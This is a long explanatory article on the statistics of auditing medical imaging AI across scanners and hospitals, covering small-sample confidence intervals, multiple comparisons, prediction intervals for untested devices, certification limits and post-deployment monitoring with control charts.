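Cheng and colleagues conclude that performance was stable for the major manufacturers and that the model is robust to variation across the main CT platforms, but the table cannot support these conclusions. An AUC compares patients with and without the condition, so it cannot be calculated for Neusoft or Canon. The interval for GE runs from almost useless to perfect performance. The perfect AUC for Philips comes from nine patients, only two of whom had impending rupture. Assuming normally distributed scores, a model with a true AUC of 0.85 would achieve a perfect result on such a sample about a third of the time. The Philips interval has no width because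 Cheng and colleagues calculated it by resampling the same nine patients, whom the model had ranked without error. Sensitivity on Philips was two out of two, which gives an exact interval from 16% to 100%. The paper also calls the model a proof of concept that needs testing at other hospitals, which is a fairer description of the evidence.

Naccour, Moawad and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification*, had a similarly small sample but drew a more careful conclusion. Their models use CT scans to predict whether lymph nodes that remain after treatment for head and neck cancer still contain living tumor. They trained on 42 patients scanned on GE machines and tested on 13 scanned on Siemens machines. The AUC was 0.881 with artificially altered training images and 0.786 without. Six of the 13 test patients had living tumor and seven did not, which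 gives 42 possible pairs of one patient with living tumor and one without. The improvement therefore amounts to ranking 37 of those pairs correctly instead of 33.

The interval for the better result runs from 0.64 to 1.00. Across the other combinations of methods that Naccour and colleagues tried, the AUC on the same 13 patients ranged from 0.30 to 0.88, so the highlighted result is the highest of many. They call the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish that the method works across scanners.

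### Many comparisons and repeated images

An audit that compares many groups will raise false alarms. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looked for differences between two models' AUCs in 156 patient subgroups. If no real differences existed, testing each subgroup at the usual 5% level would produce about eight significant results. Only 57 of the subgroups had enough patients for an adequate test, and confidence intervals were unreliable below about 100 patients per subgroup.

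The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each subgroup with all the other patients at a fixed threshold. The correction suits a search for problems, where each alarm takes time to investigate. It is dangerous if auditors treat a lack of significant results as a pass, because testing more subgroups makes the correction stricter and a bad device easier to miss.

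No correction for multiple comparisons is needed when the model must be shown to meet a minimum or stay within a margin on every device. An unsafe model then passes only if its failing device passes by chance, and testing more devices does not increase that risk. However, more devices do make a good model more likely to fail. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing on each of three devices and the results are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing on all three. Auditors should therefore plan for more cases per device as the number of devices grows.

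Repeated images cause a different error, because they make a sample look larger than it is. If a tumor is hard to see in one view of the breast, it is often hard to see in the other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* cites work by the statistician Nancy Obuchowski showing that tests which ignore this correlation report significant differences too often. For m images per patient with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

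$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_{\text{images}}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Two views of each of 35 cancers make 70 images. If the correlation between the two views is 0.8, the 70 images carry about as much information as 39 independent images, barely more than the number of women. Screening the same women repeatedly causes the same problem, as in the Danish study, where 249,402 mammograms came from 149,495 women.

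Auditors can avoid treating images from the same patient as independent by counting one result per patient, or by resampling whole patients with all their images when they calculate confidence intervals. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for non-inferiority tests on such grouped data. Images from the same scanner are also grouped, so even thousands of them provide little evidence about other scanners of the same model.

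### What small sites can do

Hospitals that use the same product and machine can pool their results. Five programs the size of the one served by St Gallen's Philips machine would collect 139 cancers in about 19 months. They would first need to check that their machines run the same software with similar settings, because in Sweden the AUC differed even between two regions that both used GE devices. Publishing each site's results beside the pooled figure lets readers see whether a site stands out.

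A large shared collection does not help if it has too few images from the device in question. The London study drew its 50,000 women from OPTIMAM, a British database of mammograms. Of the 45,602 women left after exclusions, more than 94% had been imaged on Hologic machines and only 271 on GE. At ordinary cancer rates, one or two of those 271 women would have cancer.

Enrichment means adding known cancers from the hospital's archive to a smaller sample of healthy women. It does not distort sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, provided that the auditors include all eligible cancers from a given period, not only the memorable ones. They should also include cancers found between screening rounds, since the cancers that radiologists detected at screening leave out many of the difficult ones. The healthy women have to come from the same machines and years as the cancers, because a mismatch can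 badly distort the results, as Schurz and colleagues showed.

Enriching a sample with cancers distorts any measure that depends on how common the disease is. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, nine in ten of the women it flags have cancer when half the sample does, but only about one in twenty do when the rate is 6 in 1,000. Auditors therefore have to weight the sample back to the real cancer rate before they report recall rates, calibration or the share of flagged women who have cancer.

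The third option is a shared validation platform such as VAI.B, which Schurz and colleagues used in Sweden. A small hospital could ask for results from its own make of machine, software version and product version, and use its own data to check specificity, failed images and the distribution of scores. If these local figures match the platform's, the platform's sensitivity figure is more credible, though not confirmed; if they differ, it may not apply at that hospital.

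A statistical technique called shrinkage can also use data from other devices to pull an uncertain estimate towards the overall average. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* suggests it for very small subgroups. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but in St Gallen it would have moved the Philips result closer to those of the two machines on which the product worked well. Auditors who use it should report each device's unadjusted result next to the adjusted one.

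## What does a passed audit establish, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a breast screening program audits its model on two machines, and the model passes on both. The auditors could state the result in one sentence:

> Version 2.1 of the model, with a threshold of 0.30, flagged at least 80% of cancers and at most 9% of all women, with 95% confidence. This result holds for each of machines A and B, running software version 1.8, among women aged 50 to 69 whom this program screened in 2024 and 2025.

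Every detail in that sentence limits the claim. With another threshold, the same model would flag a different share of the cancers, and a software update could shift its scores, as happened in Grampian. The auditors should add how many images the model could not process. They should also explain how the hospital established the diagnoses, because a model that passed against one radiologist's labels could fail against another's. In an experiment described in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52 of them.

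The 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in which women attended. If the model's true sensitivity on a machine were exactly 80%, it would have at most about a 2.5% chance of passing a single audit there. But a vendor that repeated the audit on new samples of women until the model passed would have about a 22% chance of success within ten attempts. Readers therefore need to know how many audits came before the one that passed.

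### Devices the audit did not test

A hospital that is about to buy a new scanner would like to conclude from a pass on several devices that the model will also work on the new one. Suppose auditors choose five types of device at random, and the model passes on all five. If a share p of all device types would fail, the chance of five passes is $(1-p)^5$. That chance is still 5% when p is 45%, so the auditors can rule out only failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence. For n devices, the limit is

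$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Randomly chosen devices, all passed | Share of devices that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Auditors don't choose devices at random, which usually makes a passed audit even weaker evidence about untested devices. They test the machines their hospital owns, which tend to be common makes that the developer probably trained the model on. An audit in St Gallen that covered only the Siemens and GE machines would have found the same sensitivity on both and missed the much lower figure on the Philips machine.

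Counting passes also ignores how much the results varied. A prediction interval uses that variation to estimate the range in which the result on one new device will probably fall. Statisticians usually calculate it on the log-odds scale, where a sensitivity Se becomes log(Se/(1 − Se)), because this keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. They assume that the true log-odds for different devices follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean over k devices and SE is its standard error, the two intervals are

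$$\text{mean: } \hat\mu \pm 1.96\,SE, \qquad \text{new device: } \hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Suppose an audit of five devices finds a mean sensitivity of 88%, or 1.99 on the log-odds scale. On that scale, the standard deviation between devices (τ) is 0.4 and the standard error of the mean (SE) is 0.2. The 95% interval for the mean is 1.60 to 2.38, or 83% to 92%. For a new device, the interval is 1.99 ± 1.42, or 64% to 97%. This calculation uses a multiplier t of 3.18 because five devices give only a rough idea of how much devices differ.

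If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, the average over all devices is comfortably above the minimum, but on the same assumptions the next device has about a 13% chance of falling below it. Testing 20 devices with the same variation between them would narrow the interval for the mean to 86–90%, but the interval for a new device would still be 76–95%. Even testing an unlimited number of devices would only narrow the interval for a new device to 77–94%, because sensitivity varies from device to device. To narrow it further, the hospital would have to test its own machine.

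Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will die. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77 (prediction interval 0.63 to 0.87), and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65 (0.23 to 1.89). A hospital that adopted the model could therefore see fewer than a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or nearly twice as many. The example compares groups of patients, but an auditor would reason about scanners in the same way.

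A prediction interval also depends on the new device resembling the tested ones, which may not hold even if the new device is better. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model's predictions can get worse when the measurements are better than those the developer had. A model may therefore perform worse after a hospital replaces an old scanner with a sharper one.

A model can even pass an audit by relying on differences between devices. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays and had an AUC of 0.78 on test images from the same hospitals. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital variables, including the make and model of the scanner, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had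 apparently relied mostly on who gets fractures and how hospitals handle those patients, and had learned little about what a fracture looks like. It could therefore do well in an audit at hospitals where those associations held and still fail elsewhere.

### Failures the audit did not find

The hip-fracture audit whose risk scores appeared earlier examined a different and much better model. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested it on 400 X-rays of emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of them with a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the unfractured hips, outperforming every radiologist on both measures.

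The team then ran the unchanged model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100.0% | 87.8% |

The AUC at Stanford was not significantly different, but the model missed 10 of 40 fractures at the threshold the team had chosen in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this would make it clinically unusable there. The sample was small, but even the upper end of the exact 95% interval for sensitivity, 87%, is well below the Adelaide figure. In a version of the paper reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), the team wrote that they had no reasonable explanation, because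 a model with a stable AUC ought to have a fairly stable sensitivity too. But if all the scores fell and kept their order, sensitivity at a fixed threshold would drop while the AUC stayed the same. We don't know whether the X-ray machines caused the fall, because the Adelaide data did not include the machine models. The team chose the second threshold, 0.0001, on the same 81 images, so it would need a test on new patients.

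In Adelaide, the model was wrong on only 10 of the 400 images. The team first compared groups defined in advance by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing unusual. A radiologist then reviewed the errors one by one and noticed that several patients had abnormal bones or joints. The team checked all 400 images and found six that showed either a severely deformed hip joint or Paget's disease, which makes bones enlarged and misshapen. The model was wrong on three of those six.

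The model also missed a fracture in which the broken parts had moved far out of place, an error a doctor would be unlikely to make. The AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so the subgroup results did not show that this could happen.

With only six patients, the true error rate on abnormal bones could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically reliable and describe them as leads to follow up. Even so, the model would have passed a strict audit with a 90% minimum for sensitivity, because the 95% interval for its sensitivity in Adelaide ran from 91.8% to 97.9%. The weakness would have remained hidden without a review of individual errors.

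Good results on a few unusual patients would not have shown that the model was reliable for such patients either. The formula for devices also applies to patients. If the model had been right on all six abnormal hips, its error rate on such hips could still have been as high as 39%. Many audits will not include anyone with a given rare condition. To have a 95% chance of including at least one patient with a condition that affects 1 in 1,000, auditors need about 3,000 patients, and the model could get that one patient right by chance.

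A passed audit also doesn't cover the patients the auditors excluded. The hip model's developers did not intend it for hips with metal implants, so the auditors removed 18,981 of the 69,344 Adelaide hip images (27%). An emergency department would see such patients every day and would need to know that the result does not apply to them.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

A model can be accurate without improving anyone's health. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers. A model flags 80 of those 85 and 10 that she would have missed, so its sensitivity is 90%. If she recalled every woman whom either she or the model flagged, they would find 95 cancers. In practice, she might dismiss six of the model's ten extra flags as false alarms. She might also feel reassured when the model flags nothing, and dismiss four of the five cancers that only she would have found. The total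 would then be 85, the same as when she worked alone.

Something like this may have happened in the United States, where hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software for mammograms in the 1990s and 2000s. Oakden-Rayner writes that the software did well in tests before deployment but brought no clinical benefit and may have caused harm. An article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, reprinted in the thesis, cites extensive evidence that people tend to trust computer systems too much.

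Accuracy studies often differ from real use in ways that affect the comparison with doctors. In the hip study, the readers were told only that the patient had made an emergency visit. The main analysis also gave radiologists no credit for answering "likely fracture, needs further imaging". When the team counted uncertain answers as findings, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.985, much closer to the model's 0.994. The team argues that the stricter count is fairer because further imaging delays surgery. That is reasonable, but the size of the model's lead depends on what doctors do after an uncertain reading.

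The St Gallen study had the opposite limitation, because Blum and colleagues simulated a program in which the product decided alone, while its developer intends it for use alongside human readers. They note that recalling women without a radiologist's involvement would not be ethically or legally permissible. Their figures therefore describe the accuracy of the product by itself on each machine, and a program that used it alongside human readers might find more or fewer cancers.

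Finding more cancers also does not guarantee better health. Of the 115 cancers that screening found in St Gallen, 27 had not yet spread beyond the tissue where they began. Some cancers of this kind would never cause harm, and finding one of those exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment.

A randomized trial can measure how the model and the way staff respond to it together affect patients' health, because researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and then compare the two groups' health. Oakden-Rayner does not believe that audits can replace such trials, but expects that many products will never undergo one, because trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky.

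So far that expectation has held. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, examined 691 products that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Public documents described a study for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomized trials. By December 2025 the FDA's list had grown to 1,357 products. Researchers had tested three of them on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The count relied on automated searches and on links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some trials, but only a very large undercount would change the conclusion that few of these products have been tested on patient outcomes.

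Even a successful trial may not show whether a model helps on a particular hospital's machines. Suppose a trial uses three makes of mammography machine. On two of them, which are used for 90% of the women, radiologists find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women with the model's help. On the third, they find 0.8 fewer per 1,000 when they use the model. Overall, the gain is 1.0 per 1,000, so the trial would be a success.

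The researchers could compare the two groups separately on each make of machine, but they would seldom have enough women. For each make, they would need about 86,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 cancers per 1,000. A trial also tests particular versions of the model and the machines' software. Trials and audits therefore complement each other. If a trial shows that a way of using a model benefits patients, and a local audit finds similar accuracy on the hospital's own machines, the hospital has good reason to expect a similar benefit, as long as its radiologists respond to the model in a similar way.

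### What certification covers

A regulator's approval does not prove that a product is safe on a particular hospital's equipment, although hospitals sometimes treat it as proof. The product in St Gallen carried the European CE mark but performed poorly on the Philips machine, and a hospital that relied on the mark would not have known this.

Part of the explanation is that manufacturers in the United States can usually sell a new product after showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. In the 2025 review, 668 of the 691 products took this route, called 510(k). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* explains that products without an equivalent predecessor have to go through a stricter process. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyzes the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance certifies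 this equivalence, but not that different products give comparable measurements or that patients benefit.

The published evidence behind clearance is also thin. The 2025 review found information on study sites for only 127 of the 691 products (18%). Those products had a median of four sites, and half had between two and seven. A policy paper, Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, cites a study of 903 FDA-approved products. Documents from the time of approval reported clinical performance studies for about half of them and stated that another quarter had none. Manufacturers may have done more testing than they published, but a hospital cannot take unpublished tests into account.

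An audit at four sites may not cover four kinds of machine, since all the sites may use the same make. Even if the product passed on four different machines chosen at random, it could still fail on up to 53% of other machines.

A certificate shows that the manufacturer may legally sell the product for a stated purpose, and a hospital should not use the product without one. But the regulator has probably never seen an image from the hospital's own scanner.

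### Can a model ever be validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A single successful test shows only that the model worked in one place at one time, but calling it "validated" implies that it works everywhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that the word is poorly defined and that readers may wrongly take it to mean that the model is approved for clinical use.

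A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital because of differences between patients that have nothing to do with equipment. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, so the AUC can fall even if the model scores each patient exactly as before. In a study of models that diagnose ovarian cancer, 26% of the patients at specialized cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at other hospitals. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centers and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. Another study tested 104 models for heart disease on new patients, and the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After adjustment for differences between the patients, it was 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

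Taken literally, the argument sets a standard that nothing could meet. Van Calster and colleagues imagine a model that has done well in tens of varied locations, on recent data, with performance that differed little between them. They call this reassuring, but not a 100% guarantee for the next location. No drug or scanner comes with that guarantee, and hospitals still have to decide what to use.

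The argument is more useful as advice that hospitals should ask how much a model's performance varies between places and whether it works well enough at their own site, rather than whether it is valid. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation studies, and they recommend one at each hospital before it introduces a model.

They also criticize studies that declare a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, since such cutoffs have no scientific basis. The same criticism could apply to an audit's pass mark, such as a minimum sensitivity of 80%. But the pass mark is a decision rule for one program, which can justify it by what its radiologists achieve and how many missed cancers it is prepared to accept. If auditors copy the figure from another hospital without such reasons, the criticism does apply.

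### A group result and a single patient

The Paragon paper, from an American health policy institute, objects instead that certification and similar tests describe how a product performs on groups, while a doctor needs to know whether it will work for a particular patient. A patient can belong to a well-represented group by age, sex and race and still have an image unlike any the model has processed. The paper adds that certifiers would need images covering many diseases and many versions of the same equipment, as well as experts to label them, and that poorer rural hospitals might be unable to afford the result.

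Paragon Health Institute proposes a tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before the model processes an image, a separate program would compare that image with the ones the developer used for training and testing. It would combine several measures, such as the image's similarity to the whole training collection and its closest match among the test images. Similarity to the test images would count for more, because the developer checked the model's performance on them. If the new image was an outlier, the doctor could choose not to use the model, check its result by other means, or give the result less weight.

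The objection is partly right. A sensitivity of 90% is an average, so it does not mean that every woman with cancer has a 90% chance of being flagged. An overall figure can hide risks such as the hip model's errors on abnormal bones. The proposed check could also help with devices, because images from an unfamiliar scanner might stand out on the first day, long before the hospital had any diagnoses.

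But the check would need its own audit. Paragon Health Institute acknowledges that an outlier warning does not predict a failure, and that researchers still have to find suitable cutoffs by testing. They would have to compare the model's error rates on many outliers and many ordinary images, which is again evidence about groups. Suppose the check marks 5% of images as outliers, and the model is wrong on 8% of those and 2% of the rest. The model would be four times as likely to be wrong on an outlier, but it would still be right on 92% of them, and 83% of its errors would occur on images that raised no warning. For example, a small tumor in an ordinary-looking breast may be very hard to find without making the image unusual.

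Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam give a broader reason for relying on group results. They consider heat maps and other explanations of single decisions too unreliable for doctors to use in judging whether a particular result is correct, and they think only careful validation of a model's overall behavior can justify its use. They compare AI with acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors trust because many trials have shown that it works, even though scientists only partly understand how. The same reasoning supports using a similarity check only after tests have shown that it catches enough errors.

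The proposal also depends on the developer's cooperation. Unlike a local audit, which needs only the model's outputs, the comparison requires access to the training and test images, so hospitals would have to upload their patients' images to the manufacturer or a company working with it.

### When is a pass enough to begin supervised use?

Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation but give no numerical rule for when to start. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the Swiss study, *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026), advises validating a model on each device beforehand and monitoring it closely afterwards, but also gives no number.

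At a minimum, the passed audit should cover every machine, software version and threshold the hospital will use. Staff also need a rule for patients outside its scope, such as those with implants or examined on a borrowed machine. Radiologists should keep reading every image, because their readings protect patients from failures the audit was too small to find.

How much evidence the hospital needs depends on what the model is allowed to change. If radiologists record their own opinion before they see the model's result, and the model can only add women to the recall list, the main danger is unnecessary recalls. A screening program can measure those quickly, so it could reasonably begin with a clear pass on specificity and an inconclusive result on sensitivity. If the model replaces a radiologist or decides which images nobody reads, an inconclusive result on sensitivity is not good enough,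 because each cancer the model misses may go unnoticed.

By these standards, a hospital in Adelaide could have begun supervised use of the hip-fracture model, with doctors reading every X-ray and disregarding the model for patients with abnormal bones. Stanford would first have needed to choose a new threshold and test it on other patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were more cautious, even about Adelaide, and planned a randomized trial next.

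## When must an audit be repeated, and who has to act on it?

A passed audit covers only one version of a model, on the machines and in the period tested. The model's vendor, the scanner's manufacturer and the hospital can each change something afterwards, and the patients change too. The hospital therefore has to know which changes invalidate the result and who may restrict the model's use until it is retested.

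### Changes that end a result's validity

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | A quick first check |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | The same image can get a different score | Run both versions on stored images |
| The hospital installs a new machine, or new software on an old one | The same breast can produce a different image | Compare the share of patients flagged before and after |
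| The hospital changes its imaging protocol, for example by lowering the dose | Contrast and noise can change | Image a phantom under both protocols |
| The patients change, for example because screening starts at a younger age | The mix of easy and difficult cases is different | Reweight the old subgroup results to the new mix |
| The hospital gives the model a different job | The new job may demand greater accuracy | Compare the old results with a pass mark for the new job |

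The quick check doesn't replace the re-audit, but it helps the hospital decide how urgent one is.

A new model version is the easiest change to check, because both versions can process the same images. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), describes such a comparison for a program that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, so a re-audit would still need expert readings or confirmed diagnoses.

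Stored images are little help after a change to the scanner's software, because the old software produced all of them. A hospital could get an equally direct comparison by keeping the unprocessed images from a few weeks around the update and asking the manufacturer to process them with both versions. The model would then score two images of a breast from a single exposure. Someone would have to arrange this before the update.

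Reweighting works only if the old audit included enough patients from the groups that are now more common. If a program begins to invite women aged 45, an audit of women aged 50 to 69 has no data on them to reweight.

A change of use can invalidate a passed audit even if the model's accuracy has not changed. A program might at first let the model add women to the recall list, and later let it decide which images a second radiologist can skip, which requires much stronger evidence on sensitivity. Use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses a model to move abnormal head scans up the reading list. The model is not approved for children, but children's scans go to the same list. A radiographer notices bleeding in a child's brain but says nothing, assuming that the model will flag it, and the report comes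 hours late.

Some changes happen too gradually to prompt an audit on a particular date, such as a slow rise in patients' average age, so a hospital also needs to repeat audits at a fixed interval. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a January 2024 statement, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend re-evaluating every model at least once a year. But their wording is inconsistent. In one summary they ask hospitals to re-evaluate performance each year, while in another they ask them only to reconsider each year whether they need to.

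### One external validation or many local ones?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals rely too much on external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Researchers often choose this data because it is available, not because it resembles the patients the model will be used on. Passing on one or a few data sets then becomes the last check before the model is used everywhere.

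Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation instead. A hospital first tests the model on its own past cases. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the outputs without showing them to staff, and compares those outputs with the eventual diagnoses. It repeats the validation for as long as it uses the model. Youssef and colleagues borrow the idea from companies that run machine-learning systems on a large scale and routinely check and update them.

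Their strongest examples are models whose inputs describe how a hospital works. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Image models have less of this problem, since a tumor in Mumbai looks much like one in Durham. But the argument still partly applies to them, because their inputs also depend on local equipment and settings.

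The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, which met the study's 5% non-inferiority margin. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Although the retrospective test had been large and successful, the live data differed enough that the threshold needed resetting.

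Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to fine-tune the model on the data they collect in silent mode. But each hospital would then have its own version, which would need its own audit on fresh cases, and hospitals could no longer simply pool their results. Also, according to the five societies, no approved radiology product allowed this kind of local tuning in January 2024.

The other objection, which Youssef and colleagues do not discuss, is that repeated audits require money, staff time and enough cases. The five societies expect that a continuous monitoring system would be too expensive for most institutions to develop, and they cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. For a small hospital, though, finding enough cases is harder than finding enough money. The Philips machine in St Gallen imaged 17 or 18 cancers a year. If a model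 flagged 16 of 18, its sensitivity would be 89%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 99%. Repeating that audit every year would take a lot of staff time and could easily miss a serious decline.

A small hospital can check its own false alarms and unprocessed images every year, but to estimate sensitivity it needs results from other hospitals that use the same product and equipment. British hospitals can find one another through the Royal College of Radiologists' registry of AI products.

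### A control chart for flagged cases

Monitoring fills the time between audits. An audit measures accuracy against confirmed diagnoses, whereas monitoring watches figures that are available immediately and warns when one of them changes. A control chart is a simple tool for this. The hospital plots the share of women the model flags each month and draws limits around the usual share p. With n screens a month, the limits are usually three standard errors away:

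$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a program that screens 1,000 women a month and recalls the 10% whom the model flags, one standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the limits are about 7.2% and 12.8%. If nothing has changed, the monthly rate will fall outside them about once in 30 years. After the software update in Grampian, Mia's monthly recall rate would have been at least 23.8%, so a chart like this would almost certainly have raised an alarm in the first month.

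A change on one machine is more likely to raise an alarm if each machine is plotted separately. Suppose five machines each image 200 of the 1,000 women, and an update raises the recall rate to 23.8% on one of them. The overall rate rises only to about 12.8%, and the combined chart has slightly less than an even chance of raising an alarm that month. A chart for the updated machine alone has wider limits because it covers fewer women, but its upper limit is still only 16.4%, so it would raise an alarm in the first month about 99% of the time.

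Small shifts take longer to detect. After a rise from 10% to 11.5%, the rate would exceed the combined chart's limit in only about one month in eleven. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up the monthly deviations, usually catches such a shift sooner. The limits also assume that months differ only by chance. In Grampian, the recall rate reached 13.2% in one month with the old software, so a hospital should set its limits from several months of its own data and not from the formula alone.

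A drift alarm doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, review methods that detect changes in the images themselves. They stress that some changes are harmless and that the proper response to a detected change is to re-evaluate the model on current data.

### What the chart can't show

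The flag rate can stay within the chart's limits even after a large loss of sensitivity. Suppose the model normally flags five of the six women with cancer among each month's 1,000. If it stopped flagging those five after a scanner update and flagged no additional healthy women, the rate would fall only from 10% to 9.5%, well inside the limits.

There are too few detected cancers to chart them instead. With an average of five a month, the standard error is about 2.2 and the lower limit would be below zero, so even a month without a detected cancer would not raise an alarm. The table assumes that the model suddenly finds half as many cancers as before.

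| Period that each point covers | Usual number of cancers | Lower limit | Chance that one point raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 | None | 0% |
| Three months | 15 | 3.4 | 6% |
| One year | 60 | 36.8 | 88% |

By the time the yearly chart triggered an alarm, the model would have missed about 30 cancers that it used to find. Radiologists might have found most of them. If radiologists record their opinion before they see the model's result, the hospital could detect the problem sooner by reviewing every cancer that they found and the model missed. A cluster of these misses on one machine would stand out after a few cases. This method fails when radiologists can't see the cancers in the new images either.

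The chart can also miss women whose images never reach the model. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the later Grampian study, a computer error kept 29.1% of the women's images from the product. If the same happened in the example program, the model would still flag 10% of the images it received, so a chart based on those images would look normal. A chart based on all women examined would show a drop to 7.1%, just below the lower limit. The safest method is to compare the number of women examined each day with the number of results.

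The five societies also suggest regularly running the model on a fixed set of difficult stored cases. This would reveal an unannounced change in the model or in the computer system around it. But the stored images never pass through the hospital's scanner again, so their scores would stay the same after a scanner update. Imaging a phantom on the same scanner each month checks the scanner itself, although a phantom cannot represent a patient.

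### What professional bodies ask of radiology departments

The five societies advise hospitals to test a product on local data before they introduce it and to repeat the test whenever the AI software or the equipment changes. If a hospital can't do a full local test, it should at least compare its scanners, protocols and patients with those in the vendor's tests. The societies also recommend recording the equipment and protocol behind every result. In their hypothetical example, a model for detecting brain hemorrhages gets worse, and the hospital uses these records to trace the problem to a single CT scanner and then to a software upgrade on that scanner. Hospitals should also decide in advance how they will work while someone investigates a failure.

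The Royal College of Radiologists turns similar advice into tasks for departments:

- Keep an inventory of AI products, including the software version in use and the year of its installation.
- Name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.
- Compare the model's results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible, and otherwise with radiologists' reports or follow-up imaging.
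- Check that results are consistent across scanners and image-processing software, and watch them especially closely after a change to either.
- Report adverse incidents to the national regulator independently of the vendor.

The College leaves each department to set sample sizes, audit intervals and alarm limits in proportion to the risk. This is sensible for a guide that covers many kinds of product, but a department can follow the advice and still run an audit too small to detect a problem. In the College's one example, the model and the radiologists disagree on 3% of cases of collapsed lung in one audit and 8% in the next. The department might then review those cases and monitor the model more closely until it understands the cause.

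Its sample protocol for auditing a collapsed-lung detector can also overstate sensitivity. A computer program searches the radiologists' reports, and experts review the cases where report and model disagree. When both are negative, the protocol counts the case as a true negative. If a new scanner makes collapsed lungs harder for both radiologists and the model to detect, the cases they both miss are left out of the sensitivity calculation, and the result is too high. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where both were negative would help, though in breast screening the sample would need to be very large.

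### The law as of December 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Most products that read medical images will count as high-risk. The article does not mention scanners, so developers and the bodies that write technical standards will have to work out whether consistent performance requires testing on scanners from several manufacturers.

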